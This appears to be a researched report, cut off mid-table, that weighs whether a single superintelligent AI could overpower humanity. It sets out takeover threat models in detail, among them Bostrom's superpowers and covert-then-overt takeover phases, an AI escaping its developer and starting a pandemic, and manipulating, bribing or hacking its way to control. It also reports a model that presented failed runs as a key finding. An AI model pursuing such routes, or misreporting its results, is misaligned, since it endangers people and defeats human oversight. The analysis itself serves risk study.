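# Could one superintelligent AI overcome humanity's advantages in numbers, physical strength and computing power?

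## What the question asks

Whether a single superintelligent AI could overpower humanity is an old question in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and dealing with people. No such system exists yet. Humanity appears to be far stronger, since it has about eight billion people, their armies and factories, and almost all the world's computers. The AI would be one program with no body, running on hardware that somebody else owns.

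Humanity has the advantage in numbers, with about 8.3 billion people in 2026 according to United Nations projections. It also holds nearly all the physical force. Governments spent roughly $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Humanity also owns the compute, meaning the hardware used to train and run AI systems and the processing it supplies. The research group Epoch AI estimated that at the start of 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. That stock had been more than doubling every year, so the figure is higher now.

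Humanity's numbers, physical strength and computing power are resources that people have, which may be more than they could use against an AI. The world's eight billion people have never all acted together. Computing power is also an unusual advantage, because the AI needs some of it to run, and a chip runs whatever software is on it, no matter who owns the chip.

### Could it win, and would it try?

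Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the usual argument for AI catastrophe into three claims before looking for flaws in it. The claims are that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future away from people. Only the third claim matters here. Whether an AI system would have a motive to overpower people is a separate question.

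*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, also separates what AI could do from what it would want to do. It assumes that people, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers what would follow. Karnofsky starts there because very few things on Earth could end civilization even if they tried, so a new one would deserve worry before anybody had settled what it wanted. That seems right as far as it goes. Equally, if no AI system could win, the motives of AI systems would matter a good deal less, though a losing attempt might still kill a great many people.

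This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI tries to overcome humanity. That is a bigger assumption than it may seem. Grace distinguishes systems that always act to get the most of what they value, and so have reason to seize any resource that would help, from "pseudo-agents", which push towards a goal without taking every opportunity. Her example of a pseudo-agent is an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but never tries to control everybody's brains to raise Walmart's margins. Such an AI would be much easier to beat. This report assumes the first kind, which steadily pursues one set of goals, but does not assume that it starts with weapons, secrecy or unlimited time.

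### What counts as one agent

"One AI" can mean several things, and the odds shift with the meaning.

If "one superintelligent AI" means one running program, a single copy of a model on a single set of machines, then humanity keeps all three advantages in full. The copy can attend to only so much at once, and the people who run the machines can stop it if they notice in time that they should.

But companies seldom run their models like that. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, and its owner can load it onto as many machines as are free, with each copy doing different work. Karnofsky's scenario begins with "a single AI system" and soon has several hundred million copies. If all of those copies count as one agent, humanity's lead in numbers shrinks or disappears.

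It is unclear whether an AI and its copies count as one AI. The copies start with the same skills and presumably the same goals, but each one meets different people and problems, and Cold Takes simply assumes that they cooperate. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives physical reasons to doubt that scattered copies could act quite as one mind. Signals between them cannot travel faster than light. The theory of distributed computing adds two more limits. When the links in a network fail, the network cannot guarantee both that every part holds the same information and that every part keeps responding. One failed process can also prevent the others from reaching agreement in finite time.

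Takahashi concludes only that there is a limit to how much computing a group of copies can apply to a decision within a given time, so extra copies eventually stop adding to the advantage. Takahashi concedes that a system able to wait is mostly unaffected by this limit. The limit would matter in a contest lasting milliseconds, but probably not much in one lasting months.

The remaining possibility is one system with human helpers. An AI might recruit them by deception or threats, as Cold Takes points out, but also by sincere promises of good treatment once it is in charge. Helpers could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Each one would leave humanity's side with one person fewer and give the AI that person's labor and money. An AI with an army's loyalty would have plenty of physical force. But helpers make it harder to say who has won. If a general uses an AI to seize a country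 and can still switch it off afterwards, the general has taken over, not the AI.

Here, "single agent" means one AI system pursuing one set of goals, and "copy" means one running instance of a model. People disagree about whether a great many copies make up one agent, so these definitions leave that open. The question does not cover the "ecosystem" Takahashi describes, in which many AI systems depend on each other, none is dominant, and people could no more shut them down than they could shut down the power grid. Humans might lose control of the future in such a world, but not to a single agent.

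### How much better than human

Writers on this subject differ widely on how capable a superhuman or superintelligent AI would be. By "superhuman", Grace means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, set a higher standard in a late-1990s paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, set a still higher standard in 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humanity as a whole, rather than just the best individual brains, in all strategically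 relevant activities, including war and economics.

People argue past each other because they define superintelligence differently. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the objection that humanity's population and diversity could overcome an AI even if it were much smarter than any individual human. This objection is serious against a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but it fails by definition against one in Barnett and Scher's sense, which outdoes all of humanity at war and economics. Bostrom's definition is therefore more useful here, because it leaves open whether a mind far better than any one person is also a match for all of them together.

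Takahashi argues that a system only slightly better than the best human would not win through its small edge in foresight alone, because the work of prediction tends to grow much faster than the size of the problem. If each further step of looking ahead multiplies the work by ten, then ten times the computing power allows one extra step, and a thousand times allows three. The benefit grows with the logarithm of the computing power, so an agent would need several orders of magnitude more of it than any rival to be sure that none could outwit it.

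There are possible exceptions to this. Takahashi allows that an agent that gains a temporary lead by chance might make it permanent before its rivals catch up. Grace's outline of the standard argument includes the possibility that some highly destructive idea may lie within reach of a mind only mildly beyond our own, in which case a small edge would be enough.

Much therefore depends on headroom, or how much better than the best humans it is possible to be at a given task. Pocket calculators show that the headroom in arithmetic is vast, but nobody knows how much there is in persuading a stranger. Some sceptics hold that human intelligence already covers most of what intelligence can do. If they are right about the tasks that matter, nobody could build an AI that is "far beyond all humans" at them.

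### What winning would involve

A takeover is an outcome in which an AI system holds decisive power and humans can no longer reverse it. An AI that blacked out a continent for a week would have caused a disaster, but it would not have taken over if people could restore the power and shut the system down. Escaping its developer's control would not be enough either. Barnett and Scher similarly reserve the term "loss of control" for humanity losing its ability to shape the future for the better, as opposed to someone losing control of a particular system.

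The definition allows for any speed. Grace's outline covers both a rapid destruction of humanity and a slow process in which AI systems accumulate power and resources until little is left for anyone else. Cold Takes describes a more violent defeat, in which everyone could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

Bostrom calls the position from which an AI could take over a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi quotes as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". A government could also hold such an advantage, and Barnett and Scher use the United States as their example. Takahashi prefers a stricter test, under which the leader must have an effective response to every possible move by its opponents. That may be too strict, because coups have succeeded against governments that had an effective response available but did not find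 it in time.

A program without a body could begin in two obvious ways, through persuasion or cyber-offence. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether honestly or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses rather than by giving good reasons. An honest offer of wages is persuasion without manipulation, and an AI with money could accomplish a lot through such offers. Cyber-offence, or hacking, means gaining unauthorized access to computer systems or disrupting them, often through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that could let an attacker in.

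Both routes first lead to access, the ability to reach a person or a machine. Control, the ability to direct that person or machine reliably while others try to prevent it, is much harder to get. For example, an intruder who can read a factory's email does not yet control the factory.

### The strongest systems in late 2026

The best public models are improving fast at tasks whose results a computer can check, but they still fall short of ordinary professional standards on work that calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According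 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the November 2026 update still shows exponential gains in some capabilities. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own employees' work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

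Some of the failures would hurt an AI trying to conquer humanity, because a long plan against alert opponents would leave little room for such mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the Epoch tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. On the other hand, Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

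How far to trust the trend is disputed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger discrepancy between estimates based on METR's benchmark and data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

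None of this describes a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A superintelligence could presumably do whatever present systems can already do to people or computer networks, but their failures are much weaker evidence of what it would fail at.

### Three positions

One position, which goes back to Bostrom, is that a single, sufficiently intelligent system could win from a weak start by manipulating people, breaking into machines and developing technology that humans could not match. A second, which Karnofsky defends, is that the outcome depends on the number of AIs, so AIs no cleverer than people could win if there were enough of them and they worked together. The third is that a single agent would lose, however clever, because intelligence cannot make up for such a large disadvantage in numbers, physical strength and computing power.

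## The case that one system could win

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) traces the argument from Turing through a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* pairs Yudkowsky with Bostrom because both argue that an AI's intelligence could leap ahead quickly and give a scenario in which it soon dominates humanity. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

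Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares see intelligence as a kind of power that can be used to gain other kinds. A system that starts with no money, machines or helpers could use its skill to acquire some, then use those to acquire more. On this view, humanity's numbers, weapons and chips protect it much less than they seem to, because an AI that gained control of them could use them too.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

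Bostrom warns in his sixth chapter against picturing a superintelligence as a very clever person, because this creates unfounded expectations about its abilities and behavior. Its skills might be very uneven. For example, it could be extraordinary at designing software but poor at conversation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers", Bostrom's term for the skills that might matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world.

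| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, getting people to act as it wishes |
| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
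| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so an AI that was only the best hacker in the world would not qualify. The high standard makes sense because the AI would face many people at once. For example, thousands of programmers wrote the software that protects a large bank, and the bank could call in others if that software failed.

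Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing the machine with the best individual brains, but he defines a superpower by comparing it with everybody together. A system could therefore be superintelligent without having any superpowers, so Bostrom has to show how it would gain them. A superpower also becomes harder to achieve as people get better tools. An AI that could have out-hacked the whole world of 2014 might not out-hack a world whose defenders have strong AI systems.

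In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that one superpower could yield the rest. He reasons that a system that can learn can raise its own intelligence, so all other intellectual abilities are "within a system's indirect reach". For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the statistician I. J. Good, who made the central point in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines.

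A very persuasive AI could also talk human researchers into improving it, and a very rich one could pay them to do so. But both approaches depend on people who might refuse. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a share-trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars and used the money to fund research into more general AI. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before tolerating that much dominance by one trader. The reply may overrate how fast governments act, but it identifies a weakness, since money is useful only while other people accept it and a lead in one field lasts only until someone changes the rules.

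Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases: pre-criticality, recursive self-improvement, covert preparation and overt implementation. Open conflict comes only in the last phase, when the AI may already have developed any superpowers it did not start with. Most of the difficulty of a takeover therefore lies in the earlier phases.

In the same chapter, Bostrom argues that spreading across much of the accessible universe would take surprisingly little ability, and that human intelligence is probably already enough. He is describing a patient, internally coordinated agent that has no opponents. His claim suggests that a system could do a great deal after beating humanity, but it has no bearing on whether the system could beat humanity.

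Some people also doubt that power grows in proportion to intelligence. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asks what would follow if a superintelligence were to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Bostrom. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) reports that they compare humanity's position to that of an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. They give several reasons. A superintelligence could find strategies that nobody can now anticipate, using science that people have not yet worked out. The switches in a computer chip operate far faster than neurons usually fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also remember more, copy itself within minutes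 and avoid some of people's irrational habits.

The comparison with cavalry assumes that the stronger side already has its weapons. A modern army beats a regiment from 1825 because it has machine guns and aircraft, which somebody had to design, build, fuel and deliver. An AI would begin with none of those. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection in *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement. The questions it lists for the chapter, "We'd Lose", include how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

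Much of their answer is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, gets access to laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself much more intelligent and eventually covers the Earth with its own machinery. Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power", and that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. AI companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could monitor the more capable ones for signs of malice.

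Kraus also finds it implausible that society would stay so careless. When the story opens, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but its developer does no real safety testing.

Some academic computer scientists make a more cautious argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) name persuasion, deception and programming as abilities that an AI could learn from human behaviour or by trial and error. They say an AI might surpass people partly because it can run many instances of itself in parallel, with fast communication between them. They also say that researchers have described ways in which humans could irreversibly lose control, and that nobody has shown these to be impossible. They treat the likelihood as unknown, so their claim is much weaker than saying that humanity would lose, and easier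 to defend.

### The argument in six premises

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the book's central argument. One premise, labelled "Superpower", is that an early superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to bring everything on Earth, including people, under its control. Betz separates this from two premises about motive. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis is that nearly all goals would give such a system a reason to acquire resources.

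On Betz's map, nothing supports the Superpower premise except a reference to Bostrom's sixth chapter. Unpacked, it comes to something like this:

1. People could build an AI far better than the best humans at the tasks that matter in such a contest.
2. Minds and computers direct humanity's workers, weapons, factories and chips.
3. The AI could influence enough of those minds.
4. The AI could breach enough of those computers.
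5. The AI could turn the access it gained into lasting control.
6. The AI could do all this before people resisted effectively.

If these premises are true, a single superintelligent AI could take over. The argument requires premises 1, 2, 5 and 6. Premises 3 and 4 are alternatives, because an AI that could influence enough people would not need to hack anything, and one that could hack enough systems would not need to influence anyone. An AI could also combine the two.

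The second premise is the least controversial. Soldiers follow orders, and most orders now pass through computers. Some devices, such as padlocks and hand-operated circuit breakers, still work without electronics, but a person has to operate them, and somebody might influence that person.

AISafety.info, an educational site about AI risk, suggests that paying people may be the most straightforward way to influence them. As an example of earning money without a body, it cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously and could have done so without being human. The site lists new technology, including weapons, as a separate way to win, but adds that the AI would need access to a laboratory, either through robots or through people it had hired or persuaded. New technology therefore belongs mostly under premise 5, as something an AI could develop with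 access it had already gained.

"Enough" is the vaguest word in the argument. If it means however many people and computers the AI needs to win, then accepting the third and fourth premises means accepting much of what is in dispute. A fair test has to specify how many in advance. It might be a few people in the right posts or most of a country's army, and those would be very different achievements.

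The AI could meet the last premise by acting very fast, by staying hidden, or by accumulating power so gradually and usefully that most people saw no reason to resist. Either speed would be enough in Grace's outline, but a fast attack leaves the AI little time to correct its mistakes, and a slow one gives people years to notice and change their minds.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

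People often ask exactly how an AI would win. Yudkowsky answers that one can know who will win without knowing how. In an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, he writes that he could not guess former world chess champion Garry Kasparov's next move any better than an ordinary grandmaster's, but would still expect Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict each turn, but he can be confident that they will reach the airport.

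Nobody could predict the moves of a much better player. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that anyone who always knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Similarly, anyone who could describe exactly how a superintelligence would win would have to be as good a strategist as the superintelligence. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to Stockfish, a modern chess program. As an AI becomes more intelligent, it becomes harder to predict its exact actions but easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

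In chess the confidence has numbers behind it. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives Stockfish a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, a rating of 2839. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player who is *d* points behind an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A gap of 706 points gives about 0.017, so Carlsen should score fewer than two points in a hundred games. Ratings of programs and of people come from largely separate pools of games, so the figure is rough, but no one doubts who would win.

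As AISafety.info notes, this argument applies only where there are so many possible strategies that a better mind has room to find surprisingly good ones. In tic-tac-toe, Arbital points out, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

*Rich domain* gives a more exact definition. A field of action is "rich" relative to human intelligence if its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search out all the best ones, and if what people know about how the field works doesn't let them easily rule out a given outcome. The essay's spectrum runs from logical tic-tac-toe to the real world, with the human brain and the internet in between. Arbital illustrates the limits of people's knowledge with the example of someone in the eleventh century who sees a sketch of an air conditioner. They would not recognize it as a way to cool a house,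 because they would lack the physics to see why it works.

The real world is surely rich in this sense, but the definition partly reflects human ignorance. It means that people cannot rule out a winning strategy, but one may not exist. Some positions cannot be won however well one plays. In chess, for example, a player with only a king left cannot checkmate the opponent.

The airport example has a similar limit. Yudkowsky says his prediction rests on his friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough and knowing enough about the city. The prediction also depends on the roads being open. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI could overcome humanity is over whether it would have any workable way to do it.

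### Whether evidence could count against it

The most common complaint about this way of arguing is that nothing could refute it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence for that claim, and is not. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.) They have an obvious stake in the matter, though that does not make their complaint wrong. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, and they open it by noting that critics say their work is helping to destroy the world.

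Yudkowsky calls his belief that Kasparov will win at chess a "testable, falsifiable prediction", because many possible final positions would prove it false. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point in the book by separating "hard calls", about the path events will take, from "easy calls", about where they will end up. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt, even though nobody can follow each molecule.

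This reply answers anyone who demands a detailed plan, but it does less to show that humanity's defeat is easy to predict. People are sure that an ice cube will melt and that Stockfish will win because they have watched many ice cubes melt and Stockfish has played many games. They have never watched a superintelligence fight a civilization. Good predictions about endpoints also usually imply something about the stages in between. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month, so others can test the prediction before the impact.

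The argument's premises can be tested separately to some extent. For example, the premise about influencing minds would look much weaker if AI systems kept improving at mathematics and programming but stayed no more persuasive than a good salesman. Measurements of persuasion and hacking can therefore count for or against the argument long before a superintelligence exists. The conclusion as a whole is harder to test, because humanity could not repeat a test it lost, but this doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

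The complaint applies most strongly to one way of defending the argument. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* concerns an exchange about *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which AI systems take over. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, examined the tools the AI might use (biotechnology, hacking and persuasion) and judged its victory "far from a slam dunk". The reply was that whatever method a superintelligence chose would probably be better than any plan people can devise. That may well be true, but someone who gives this answer to every objection is no longer letting evidence about particular routes count, and so can't consistently cite good results in persuasion or hacking as support.

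A related objection is that "it would win because it is more intelligent" explains nothing. One contributor to *The Futility of Intelligence* replies that such statements are ordinary and useful. It is reasonable to say that General Lee won a battle because he was intelligent, just as it is reasonable to call a cheetah fast without describing its muscles. This reply is right as long as the intelligence can be measured apart from the victory, as Kasparov's skill can be measured from his earlier games. If the only evidence that a system was intelligent enough to win was that it won, its intelligence would not explain the victory.

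### Does "intelligence" keep the same meaning?

Müller and Cannon argue that the conclusion of the usual argument for catastrophe from AI doesn't follow from its premises, because the argument uses a word in two senses. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity.

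Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence of the sort people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. On that reading, the conclusion does not follow.

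Müller and Cannon also test the argument using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they see no reason why a mind so much more capable than a human one could not reconsider its goals, as people sometimes do. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the AI would be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person without threatening anyone, because they work within a fixed "frame", the board and its rules. To become a threat, such a program would have to reason about things outside that frame, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is.

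Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. The usual argument assumes that the program could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it might do better by killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why a system able to have those thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

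Häggström replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence, and he cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but it would judge them by its current goal. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, if asked to consider protecting ecosystems instead, would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would almost always keep its original goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal.

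He also calls the claim that some thoughts would not be "accessible" to the Go program ambiguous. The program could consider any thought that a person can, but it would not necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program values only winning at Go, then "killing all humans has negative utility" is false by its own measure of utility, as long as killing them doesn't make it win fewer games.

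Häggström concedes that he could be wrong if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel anyone to act accordingly. He calls the combination of all three conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but admits that his defence is slightly circular, since it assumes that an AI could have a stable final goal. Müller and Cannon also say that they may have made a mistake, and that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still do very great damage.

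Häggström seems to have the stronger argument. Müller and Cannon themselves cite one definition of instrumental intelligence as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". A program that can only play Go has very little intelligence in this sense. A highly intelligent system could pursue its goal outside the game, and the definition doesn't require it to question that goal.

Most of their disagreement is about what an AI would want. If the AI is assumed to be trying to win, neither the premise about goals nor the alleged change of meaning matters. The question about frames remains, and it is a question about breadth of ability. A system could be far better than people at problems with fixed rules and still be mediocre at working out what matters in an unfamiliar situation, and a takeover would probably involve many unfamiliar situations.

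A similar change of meaning can occur in the six premises. "Far better than the best humans" might be true of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but false of dealing with suspicious strangers. Someone who used results in mathematics to establish the first premise, then used that premise to support the one about influencing minds, would be making the mistake that Müller and Cannon describe. The argument is valid only if the AI is far better at the tasks that the later premises depend on.

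### How the probabilities combine

A valid argument can still have an improbable conclusion if it depends on many uncertain premises. Purely as an illustration, suppose that each of the six premises has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four required premises are true is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance that at least one of the two routes works is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The chance of both is the product, 22%.

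But the premises are probably not independent. If abilities in general can go far beyond the human level, then persuasion, hacking and planning may all be easier for an AI than they look. For example, suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which each premise has a 90% chance of being true and one in which each has a 50% chance. Each premise still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of an AI victory rises to 35%.

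| How the two routes work | Premises independent | Premises correlated |
|---|---|---|
| The AI needs both persuasion and hacking | 12% | 27% |
| Only one route is available | 17% | 31% |
| Either route is enough | 22% | 35% |

A second route helps the AI less than one might expect. Even if one of the routes were certain to work, the total probability could not exceed 24% if the four remaining premises were independent, or 36% if they were correlated. Correlation makes a bigger difference than a second route. It slightly lowers the chance that at least one route works, from 91% to 87%, because the routes tend to fail together, but it raises the chance that all the required premises are true by much more.

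Bostrom's claim that one superpower could yield the others amounts to saying that the premises are strongly correlated. Headroom could link them, but so could early alertness among companies and governments, which would make it harder for an AI to influence people, break into computers, keep control and stay ahead of resistance. In the example, the AI's chance of winning is 65% in the favourable world and 5% in the unfavourable one. Finding out which world we live in would change the estimate far more than a slightly better figure for any one premise.

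However strongly its premises are correlated, the argument can't be more probable than the least certain premise it requires. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. For the argument to support that figure, each required premise would have to be at least 99.5% certain, including the premise that access becomes lasting control.

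However, doubts about one particular story count for less than they may seem to. Sable's takeover requires a long series of specific events, so it is much less likely than the general claim that some AI could win somehow. Even if a laboratory's locks would have stopped Sable, another AI might not have needed the laboratory. Close monitoring of AI systems would be a more general obstacle because it could expose many kinds of plans.

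## The case that the number of AIs decides

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, as long as there were enough of them. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy. He went to work for Anthropic in 2025. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president.

Karnofsky agrees with the sceptics that numbers and resources matter in a conflict. In Cold Takes he recaps Bostrom's case for superintelligence and says many readers will already find it convincing. He then sets it aside because he thinks AIs of roughly human ability could come to have greater numbers and more resources than people. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he advises anyone who doubts that being "smart" brings much power to forget about that idea. He believes the whole case for extreme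 concern about AI can be made assuming that no AI will ever be smarter than a human.

If he is right, the argument no longer requires the premise that people could build an AI far better than the best humans. But it depends much more on the assumption that the AIs act together, which is built into the story of a single mastermind.

### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, and how much to run it. He imagines that around 2036 somebody trains a single AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer). Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing that went into training could therefore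 run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each. The number is so large because a developer pays the enormous cost of training only once, while each copy is cheap to run. Karnofsky compares this with what Microsoft spent on developing Windows and what it costs him to run Windows on his own computer.

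Strictly, the result is 300 million copy-years, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, the machines must have been four times as powerful and could run 1.2 billion.

Karnofsky points out that several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the active and reserve members of the US armed forces. They would also equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. The comparison with Intel and Google is the fairest, because the copies would be doing desk work. The comparison with the armed forces conveys the size of the group but is a poor guide to its strength, because a soldier can do physical things such as carry a rifle and stand guard at a door.

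Karnofsky treats these numbers as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and work out how to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks there could quickly be billions of them, with skills like those of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders, and that their "virtual economy" could grow at least as big as the human one.

### The assumptions four years later

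Both of Karnofsky's inputs are too high for the models of 2025 and 2026, but the errors partly cancel. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s for running models, and that they performed around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate per chip, all the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 would have needed about nine years to perform 10³⁰ FLOP. Training tends to use chips more efficiently, but a training run of that size was still far beyond any one company.

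Running a model also takes less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word), and that a person thinks at a rate of roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight a second. A copy of GPT-5 producing text at that speed would need between one and five trillion FLOP per second, which is 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky's figure.

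A token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a human thought, though. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, so matching a full day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, rather than 240,000. Epoch AI combines the two methods and estimates that OpenAI has about 7 million "digital workers", counting only the tasks that AI can already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate for the human brain gives only about 100,000, and using Karnofsky's figure for running an AI instead would give 1.2 million, so no single estimate deserves much trust.

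Two other estimates are for later dates. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates how many AI copies one leading company could run at the end of 2027, after large gains in efficiency. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of the memory chips that limit production of AI hardware to estimate how many sessions of today's most capable models that hardware could run at once.

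| Estimate | Hardware | AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One company's training run, around 2036 | 300 million copies for a year |
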